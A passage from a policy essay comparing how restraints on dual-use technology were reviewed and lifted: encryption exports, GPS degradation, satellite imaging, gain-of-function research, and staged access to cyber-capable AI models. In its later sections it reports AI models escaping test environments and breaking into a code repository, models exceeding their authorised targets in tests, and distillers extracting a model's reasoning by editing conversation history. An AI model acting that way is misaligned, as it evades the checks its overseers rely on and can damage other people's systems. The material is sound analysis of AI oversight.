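That distinction was also hard to defend in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules violated the Constitution. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

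Software companies had complained for years about having to maintain a version of each product with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives were sponsoring a bill to relax the export controls.

All four pressures grew in the same few years, so it's hard to say which mattered most. But I'm wary of concluding that the restraint did nothing.

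Most people never looked for encryption software and used the browser that came with their computer. Outside the United States, that browser often used weak keys, so the export limit probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users much more than for criminals or foreign governments.

The weak versions also remained in software after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on export-strength keys from the 1990s. If a developer restrains a capability by distributing a weakened version, that version may stay in use long after the restraint ends.

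### What the one-time review kept

Under the 2000 rules, an exporter described a product to the government, waited for the technical review, and could then sell it to most customers without asking again. For publicly available source code, the exporter generally only had to send the government a copy or an internet address.

The government had given up most of its power to approve customers case by case, but it still learned how new products worked, often before foreigners could buy them. That knowledge is useful to an agency that may later have to deal with those products. The review requirement was also easier to sustain than the limit on key length, because a company loses much less business by showing its product to the government than by being unable to sell it. Where equivalent products are already available elsewhere, a government may be able to keep a right to inspect products even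 after it loses the right to refuse their sale.

### GPS: ending a restraint early

GPS satellites broadcast timed signals from which a receiver calculates its position. The US military built in a feature called Selective Availability, which added errors that only authorised users could remove. According to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, the military turned it on in March 1990, and civilian positions were then accurate to within about 100 metres 95 percent of the time.

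The restraint soon became inconvenient for the military itself. In September 1990 the military set the errors to zero to support its operations in the Gulf, where many American troops carried civilian receivers. It did not restore them until July 1991.

Civilian users also found a way round the errors deliberately added to their GPS signal. A receiver at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS reports, work out the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running this service along American coasts. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) put the Department of Transportation in charge of developing government systems more accurate than the basic civilian signal, although another department was still adding the errors.

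In the same policy, the government announced that it intended to end the degradation within a decade while giving the armed forces time to prepare. From 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue it, after a joint recommendation from the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Transportation, the Director of Central Intelligence and the heads of other agencies. The ten-year limit was only a statement of intent, so the errors would stay if the president did nothing.

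The first review happened on time and ended the restraint almost six years early. Secretary of Defense William Cohen sent his recommendation on 26 April 2000, and President Clinton signed the order on 28 April. The errors stopped on 2 May, making civilian receivers up to ten times more accurate. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, gave the example of an ambulance crew that could now tell which side of a motorway to go to.

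Declassified memos from the Clinton Presidential Library (2026) show what evidence reviewers used in deciding to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal. White House staff warned that the decision was "not risk-free", but a recent threat assessment had found that enemy weapons using GPS for targeting "have not materialized as expected". The military had also shown that it could block GPS in a single region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide. Cohen concluded that the degradation had little military use and that the benefits of better civilian GPS far outweighed it, and the agencies agreed unanimously.

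This is close to how an adaptation buffer should work. The government announced that a restraint would end, the military used the next four years to develop a narrower replacement, and reviewers checked that the replacement worked before removing the restraint. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it worked, because most of Cohen's memo remains secret.

The memos also contain a motive that Clinton left out of his public statement. The White House hoped that better free GPS would discourage European governments from building Galileo, the satellite navigation system they were considering. It didn't, and Galileo began offering services in 2016. Europeans had reason to want a system that a foreign military couldn't degrade, and Clinton's order told the Defense Department to preserve its ability to restore the errors.

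Keeping that option made the decision much easier. If the threat assessment had turned out to be wrong, the military could have restored the errors with a command to the satellites. GPS resembles served access in this respect, although restoring the errors would have become more disruptive each year as airlines, phone networks and emergency services came to depend on the better signal. The government gave up the option gradually. *Major GPS Policy Documents* lists a 2007 decision to leave the feature out of GPS III, the next generation of satellites.

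### Satellite images: limits that expire unless someone defends them

American companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to operate satellites that photograph the Earth. The pictures are useful to farmers and insurers, but they can also reveal the movements of American troops. Under the 2006 rules, limits on what a satellite could photograph stayed in place until the government wrote a new regulation, according to Breaking Defense's *Commerce slashes restrictions on remote sensing sats* (2020). Writing a regulation takes years, so a limit could easily outlast the technical lead that justified it.

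NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) replaced those rules. A draft had divided satellites into low-risk and high-risk categories, but the final version, as The Space Review explains, divides them into three tiers based on whether similar data is already on the market. A satellite goes in Tier 1 and faces few rules if foreign companies outside NOAA's control already produce substantially the same data. Tier 3 is for satellites whose data no other company, American or foreign, offers. Tier 2 covers the cases in between.

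Toh and Jain's formula for AI lacks such a comparison. Making the comparison requires the regulator to track foreign products and someone to decide what "substantially the same" means.

Tier 3 satellites can carry temporary conditions, such as a limit on how sharp certain pictures may be. The National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing of Private Remote Sensing* describes how they end:

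1. A condition lasts one year.
2. The department that asked for it, usually Defense or State, can request up to two extensions of a year each. It has to show that the condition is still necessary, and Commerce reviews the request and notifies the company.
3. After three years the condition ends unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State asks for more time. The secretaries can't delegate this request.

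The last step gives the government a reason not to delay, because the restriction ends unless a cabinet secretary takes responsibility for the request. Most secretaries have more urgent work than defending an outdated limit on one company's camera. The temporary conditions act as an adaptation buffer with a maximum length. The National Law Review describes their purpose as giving the government enough time to reduce the harm, for example by learning to hide what the new satellites can see.

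The government also may not add conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. This protection makes it easier for companies to raise money for a satellite, but it means officials have to anticipate the dangers before launch. Such a promise would be riskier for an AI model whose abilities become clear only in use.

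Breaking Defense (2023) reports that 23 companies held Tier 3 licences in early 2023. The first conditions reached their three-year limit and expired permanently on 19 July that year. A Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the Defense Department hadn't made a compelling case for continuing them and called this "a healthy process". NOAA says a few conditions remained at the request of the Secretary of Defense, who must confirm each year that they are still necessary.

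The review met its deadline, and access widened for most of the affected companies. The evidence is harder to assess because conditions differ from company to company, and NOAA's licensing office didn't publish a detailed list of the conditions it had lifted or its arguments for those it kept. It is also unclear how far foreign competitors had caught up. NOAA's administrator, Rick Spinrad, said at the time that American capabilities led the world, which suggests that some restrictions ended before rivals could match the satellites they covered.

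The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because it promotes the industry whose licences it reviews. The overcautious reviewer described earlier fears blame for a bad release, but a department judged by the success of American companies may be too permissive. That tendency is stronger because Defense and State bear the burden of proof. This may be acceptable for satellite pictures, since the military can move or cover what it wants to hide, but it would be dangerous for a capability that nobody knows how to defend against.

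### Bird flu: sixty days that became a year

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, for instance to see which mutations might let an animal virus infect people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another.

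After an outcry, 39 flu researchers announced on 20 January 2012 that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and scientists discuss the risks. But they didn't say who would decide whether to resume, what evidence would be enough, or what would happen when the 60 days ended. The discussions were still going on when that period ended in March, and the researchers extended the pause. They lifted it on 23 January 2013 for countries that had decided on safety conditions. Scientists with US funding had to wait a little longer for the US government's new criteria.

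The pause was voluntary, so the researchers could end it themselves. They continued it for six times as long as they had promised, probably because they would have lost funding and public trust if they had restarted without government support. Informal pressure can thus extend a restraint beyond its formal term, but it gives nobody a clear way to finish the review.

An American advisory board had first asked the journals to leave out important details of the findings that started the dispute, but it changed its mind at the end of March 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so other virologists could read how to do the experiments while the pause on new ones was still in effect.

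### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The White House also asked researchers who already had funding to stop such work voluntarily. The pause had no end date and would continue until the government had a new policy.

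This time the review had a clear plan. The government commissioned a study of more than a thousand pages on risks and benefits, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need additional oversight.

The advisers reached that conclusion 19 months into the pause, and the government took another 19 months to act on it. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services adopted its own rules and lifted the pause on 19 December that year. An agreement that sets a deadline for the evidence but not for the decision can cause the same delay.

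The new rules replaced the general pause with case-by-case approval. A panel at the department reviewed proposals for the riskiest experiments before they could receive federal money. In early 2019 journalists discovered that the department had approved two bird flu projects, including work by Fouchier and Kawaoka, without announcing it. Critics objected that they couldn't tell who had reviewed the projects or why the panel had accepted them.

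Research outside the pause continued. A Canadian team funded by a private company rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by mail, for about $100,000. It published the method in January 2018. Horsepox wasn't among the viruses the pause covered, and the pause wouldn't have applied to privately funded research or to a Canadian university anyway. A government that restricts only the research it funds can slow its own scientists without slowing the field.

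### The ban and review of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. Reason (2025) noted in September that no policy had appeared, and saw signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was still paying for risky work on viruses. The policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

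The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven worrying outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. What the government will fund depends on how likely an experiment is to lead to one of these, provided the result could also do serious harm to society:

- If the experiment aims at such an outcome or has a substantial risk of producing it, federal funding is prohibited.
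- If it could potentially produce one, the government may fund it after an outside review meant to ensure that it doesn't fall under the ban.
- If experts consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the experiment needs neither a ban nor that review.

Scientists first have to classify their own experiment and confirm the classification in writing. Two competent virologists could disagree about whether a mutation study has a "substantial" risk of changing which animals a virus infects or merely a "non-trivial" one, and a laboratory that makes a mistake can lose its federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear. The previous rules relied more on lists, which are easier to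 apply but miss unlisted dangers.

The review is more open than the one it replaces. A single body for the whole government will publish its members' names and report every year on its recommendations. It should normally finish each review within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers say their work isn't affected. Federal agencies set the body up and its members can include officials, so it is more independent of the laboratories than of the government, though the policy calls it an independent third party. It only makes recommendations, so the funding agency keeps the right to refuse.

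NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that projects already flagged stay paused until the agencies have published their guidance and set up the review body. By the policy's own deadlines, the body was due by 18 October 2026 and the guidance for research institutions by 17 November, though another passage gives departments 180 days for their guidance, which would mean mid-January 2027. It is unclear whether the agencies met the earlier dates, and the policy sets no penalty for missing a deadline. The delay burdens the laboratories, but only the government can end it.

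Once the system is running, the White House must review the policy at least every four years, but the ban doesn't expire if the review is late. The policy includes no estimate of how likely an accident is or how much the prohibited research has contributed to vaccines, so later reviewers will have no official baseline for judging whether the ban was worthwhile. The American Society for Microbiology argues that stopping such broad categories of research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. One of the society's officers would rather spend money on safer laboratories and better training.

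The policy still covers only research at institutions that receive federal money, although the government is considering rules for private funding. It also exempts most purely computational work. A scientist may use software to design a dangerous virus, unless the project involves a country or organisation on a restricted list, and the controls begin when a proposal includes plans to make the virus. Starting the controls there is reasonable if making the virus is the difficult part, but they protect less as laboratory work gets easier or as designs reach people who don't need federal funding. The White House is to convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

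### How far these cases can guide other restraints

The restraints with the clearest dates generally ended on time, while most of those that depended on a new policy ran late:

| Restraint | Planned length | What happened | Result if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56-bit encryption permission | Two years | Wider permission on the last day | Stricter limit returned |
| GPS degradation | Up to ten years | Ended after about four | Degradation continued |
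| Tier 3 satellite conditions | Up to three years, with rare exceptions | Most of the first set ended after three | Conditions lapsed |
| H5N1 pause | 60 days | Ended after a year | Not specified |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | Until a new policy | Ended after three years and two months | Pause continued |
| Gain-of-function suspension of 2025 | New policy within 120 days | Policy after more than 14 months, with projects still paused | Suspension continues |

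The dates alone may not explain the outcomes, because the cases differ in other ways. Software and satellite companies were losing sales and could lobby for an end to the limits, while the virologists had fewer powerful allies and faced a frightened public. The H5N1 pause also had an end date, but the researchers continued it for ten months after that. The GPS restraint would have continued by default, but it ended early because its main defender, the Defense Department, no longer wanted it. A fixed date probably helps, but six cases are too few to separate its effect from that of money, public fear or a reviewer's change of position.

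The selection is also biased towards restraints that ended or caused an argument, because a restraint that works quietly may leave hardly any public records. The few satellite conditions that the Defense Department kept could be the most valuable of all, but outsiders can't evaluate them. All the government restraints here are American, so they provide little evidence about how a review would go between rival states.

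It is equally hard to show that widening access was safe. Suppose none of the five completed relaxations in the table caused a disaster, though some people would dispute this for pathogen research because the origin of Covid-19 remains unresolved. If each had independently carried a 45 percent chance of disaster, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of five good outcomes. A clean record this short can't rule out even large risks, and it provides almost no evidence about a danger that appears once in a hundred releases.

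## Observation: access programmes run by AI developers

AI developers have given access to their own models in stages since 2019, usually without giving anyone else the right to block the next stage. They publish some of their reasons and findings, so outsiders can partly check what the developers learned from each stage and whether it affected the next one.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

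On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given a short prompt, it could write several coherent paragraphs, though OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights.

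The company promised to discuss the decision publicly in six months but set no date for releasing the full model. In May it switched to a staged release, with larger versions to follow one at a time.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A list of possible misuses |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of this quality |
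| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but showed little technical understanding and posted no clearly malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues concede that this method can detect amateurs but not a government or a careful criminal group. The monitoring also mostly tested the smaller versions, which were less useful for misuse.

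Four outside institutions studied versions of GPT-2 that OpenAI had not yet published. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the third version of GPT-2 in the same announcement. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.

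By November the Cornell team had credibility scores for three sizes of the model: 6.07 out of 10 for the second version, 6.72 for the third and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model, but comparing each size only with the previous one can hide a cumulative increase.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and one post in a hundred were machine-written, about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

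OpenAI had said that malicious use or a partner's findings could change its release plan. But it didn't say in its updates how convincing the model's text would have to be, or how much misuse it would have to see, before it stopped the release. OpenAI alone decided when each stage ended, and every stage ended in release.

The hold probably delayed the full model's spread. In August nobody had published an equivalent. By November students at Brown University had published a similar model and other developers had released larger ones, so replication took between six and nine months. One researcher in Munich who had planned to publish his own copy changed his mind after talking to others in the field. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule in the last months partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

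### What the critics of GPT-2's release wanted

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that OpenAI had let journalists try the full model while refusing academics. It called for researchers to get access and for a wider group of experts to take part in such decisions. It also said OpenAI's list of dangers fell far short of a rigorous risk assessment.

OpenAI had compared its decision to responsible disclosure, the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF answered that this practice always ends in publication and that fake news has no manufacturer who can fix it. Nine months of work did not produce a reliable detector, which supports EFF's second point.

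In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor of the AI magazine The Gradient, distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Zhang argues that deceptive technologies lose much of their power once the public knows about them, so publicity protects people better than secrecy. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a specific release date. The Gradient also published an opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which argues that a developer was right to consider misuse before publishing because fake media had never been so easy to make or people so dependent on social media.

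*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later recommended that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. This would have answered some of EFF's concerns, because auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published something embarrassing. The AI developers that started access programmes in 2026 have not adopted this idea. They decide whom to admit themselves, in some cases together with the US government.

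### Claude Mythos Preview: a head start for software defenders

Responsible disclosure is a much better fit for a model that finds software flaws than it was for GPT-2, because somebody can repair the flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

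Anthropic chose the partners and offered up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It promised a public report on lessons and repairs within 90 days. It said it would have to develop safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before widening access to models of this strength, and it set no date for doing so.

The next stage came eight weeks later, on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met the company's security requirements. Many of them ran power, water, health or communications services, while few in the first group did. The new organisations included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing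 cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic said it had worked with its partners and the US government before the expansion. But it announced the decision itself, and it did not say anyone else had a right to refuse.

It also estimated that other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools before then. After the expansion, the programme had about 200 members, at most 0.2 percent of that number. Many members maintain software that millions of people use, so the programme protected far more people than those it gave access to. But Microsoft's repairs to Windows do little for a small hospital whose own network is badly configured.

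### One model, sold in two forms

On 2 June Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. Later that month it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's safeguards blocked cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders. The US government soon ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, and Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

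Their September successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. But if a user asks it to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), attack a network as a test, or search compiled software for flaws, the safeguards pass the request to one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models. Mythos 5.1 can do this work for approved users.

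Anthropic first blocked flaw-finding in Fable 5 and then allowed it in Fable 5.1, so it widened access by function as well as by user. It credits this change and more precise filters with cutting interruptions in its coding tool by about 60 percent. Two outside organisations and the testing company Gray Swan tried to defeat the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a bypass it would class as critical.

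The public version, Fable 5.1, is somewhat weaker even at ordinary work. It scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the five-point gap is a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance for legitimate users on that test.

In August Anthropic found another way to widen access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a result, such as a suggested repair. The customer can't ask for an attack because the product accepts no such request. Anthropic's code-scanning product began working this way for enterprise customers. They could scan only code they owned, and a person had to approve every repair. For a hospital that cannot pass a strict identity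 check or employ security researchers, such a product may be more useful than direct access. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

### How Anthropic vets its users

On 6 October Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three, and said that members of Project Glasswing would move to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

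| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main entry test | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
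| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Defense Access is close to advance consent for a class of users, because almost any security worker who passes the checks can join within days. Specialized Access uses case-by-case consent, with Anthropic and the US government examining each application together. While a company waits for a decision on a higher tier, it gets access to a lower one if it qualifies for that tier.

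Applicants must also declare that they take certain security measures. Red Team applicants, for instance, must run background checks on their staff and use logins that a fake website can't steal. Firms attest to these measures themselves, whereas Anthropic asks for stronger outside evidence of their expertise, such as a public certificate. The system is therefore probably better at keeping out impostors than at identifying a genuine security company with a careless employee.

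Anthropic keeps users' requests and the model's answers to look for misuse. For Mythos models, it normally keeps them for 30 days, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though some customers are exempt. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It may also remove access for selling a service based on the model without separate approval. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its tier's user limit, all its teams lose access until it is back within the limit.

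A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic makes the decision again. This lets applicants quickly correct a missing document, but it offers less protection to a researcher who thinks Anthropic rejected them for criticising the company. The most important date for existing members is 15 December 2026, when the login rules for Defense Access get stricter. The change doesn't commit Anthropic to reviewing whether the tiers are still necessary.

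The rules let a security firm serve hospitals that never join the programme, if the firm's staff operate the model and check what they hand over. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which the customer can prompt the model. A new testing firm with no public record must wait until it has been registered for a year. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, although its June expansion had covered more than 15 countries, so a foreign defender trusted with an earlier model could be unable to get the next one.

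Price also excluded people, but less so over time. After the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two thirds less.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI admitted many more people early on. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February in which individual security workers could verify their identity automatically and then get fewer refusals. A limited set of organisations could use even more permissive models.

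In April OpenAI added tiers to its cyber access programme and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to examine compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much smaller programme that month.

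OpenAI and Anthropic weighed the same danger differently, though their models weren't equally strong. OpenAI relied on identity checks to keep attackers out of a large group of users, while Anthropic kept its group small enough to know the members. With thousands of users, even a very good identity check will admit some people who later misuse the model or have their passwords stolen.

By August OpenAI had renamed the main tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red:

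- Blue is for most defenders. It gives them OpenAI's general model with the outer cyber filters removed, but the model can still refuse some requests that would be useful to attackers, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*.
- Red is for authorised testing that includes writing exploits. Its users get models that OpenAI has trained for this purpose, since removing filters doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training.

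Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many vetted defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* summarises a TechCrunch report in which some researchers said that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed. That argument depends on how close the open-weight models are to the restricted one in capability.

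### Astra, and the part of it that OpenAI held back

In early August OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests. According to the company's launch announcement, it began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refused advanced cyber requests.

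OpenAI therefore released the model and continued to restrict one use of it. On 5 November it gave some Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with further training for authorised security research. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks on a test of attacking systems remotely, while Astra refused every one, even for users with Blue access. These results suggest that the refusals worked on ordinary requests, but they do not show how well the refusals would hold against someone determined to get round them.

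CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave the model the highest cybersecurity rating in its safety framework and planned to extend access to all approved Red customers "over the coming weeks", a phrase that commits it to no specific date or test. On the same day, OpenAI opened the previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to all Red customers, about twelve weeks after introducing it. OpenAI seems to widen access to an older cyber model when it releases a stronger one, which ties the timing more to its product schedule than to how many flaws defenders have repaired.

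OpenAI says it refined its safeguards before the launch following outside testing by the industrial security company Dragos. Dragos tried OpenAI's cyber models in a mock power plant, where GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software that engineers use to manage protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The review was useful, but Dragos was OpenAI's partner and had no announced power to stop the release.

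OpenAI also places technical limits on access. By default, the model accepts API requests only from networks OpenAI has approved, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. OpenAI monitors cyber work, checks whether the model's actions match what the user is authorised to do, and limits requests that could severely damage essential services.

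### Flaws found, and flaws repaired

Anthropic reported in June that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's early examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have repaired both.

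For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash reveals almost nothing, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute it to check that the company already had them in April. This lets a developer prove some of its claims later without helping attackers now. A hash can't prove that a flaw is serious or that the 10,000 figure is right.

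The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of how much security improved. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, and users still have to install the repairs. A list of 10,000 unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any attacker who stole it.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Cyber give more detail about this gap:

- In the Firefox browser, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing repairs.
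- In the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most servers, it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws, of which 588 were previously unknown. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same testing system.
- OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed repairs. Work on other repairs was still in progress at launch, according to ETV Bharat.

The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, instead reports that the owners had already patched all the flaws. That is hard to reconcile with repairs still in progress, and ETV Bharat's account is closer to what OpenAI announced. The Firefox result is the best supported, because Mozilla judged the severity and had to change its own code. International Business Times notes that independent verification of the other results is limited.

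The Linux project cost $1.2 million, according to the TechCrunch report that The Vanguard USA summarises, or about $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. A well-funded criminal group could afford that if it had the model. Small open-source projects may not have the staff to review the reports, even when the scanning is free. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with few resources.

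Nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions prevented. Defenders would have found many of the same flaws with a public model, so the benefit of the restricted period is the number of flaws they repaired before attackers could have found them. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know the date of each repair and roughly when attackers obtained a comparable model.

### Getting round the vetting

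A person who fails the entry test may try to copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says people do this on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. Distillers had extracted the model's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning, so with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer interface from doing this. OpenAI also reports growing misuse, including by groups trying to distill its models. People can therefore use served access to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, and the model they train may have no safeguards.

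A model can also exceed its user's permissions, which vetting users does not prevent. Over the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from their test environments and broke into part of a large online code repository, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI says it included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. Without special instructions to stay within bounds, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07 percent of graded test runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The rate may differ in real networks, where the limits are less clear.

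Counts of rejected applicants, removed users and confirmed misuse would help outsiders judge a programme's vetting. A programme that admits thousands of people and removes none might have trustworthy users or poor monitoring.

### Biology: a smaller and slower programme

Biology has the same split between public and vetted access, since some biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's Fable models send research and drug-development questions to the less capable Opus models. In September, Anthropic announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which gives approved professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to their research. Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants but did not say how many.

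The excluded researchers were losing access to a substantial capability. In Anthropic's tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 chosen targets did so, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15 percent. Two outside organisations tested the designs in the laboratory, so the result doesn't depend only on Anthropic's own measurements. Designing such proteins is an early step in developing many drugs.

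Anthropic says its September biology filters blocked 85 percent fewer harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than its first filters. This mainly helped patients and students, because the new filters still blocked professional research. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, life scientists could apply for access. But a head start may help less in biology than in software, because a cyber defender can use the restricted model to repair a flaw within a week, while a new vaccine or drug takes much longer to reach people.

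### The Cursor dispute

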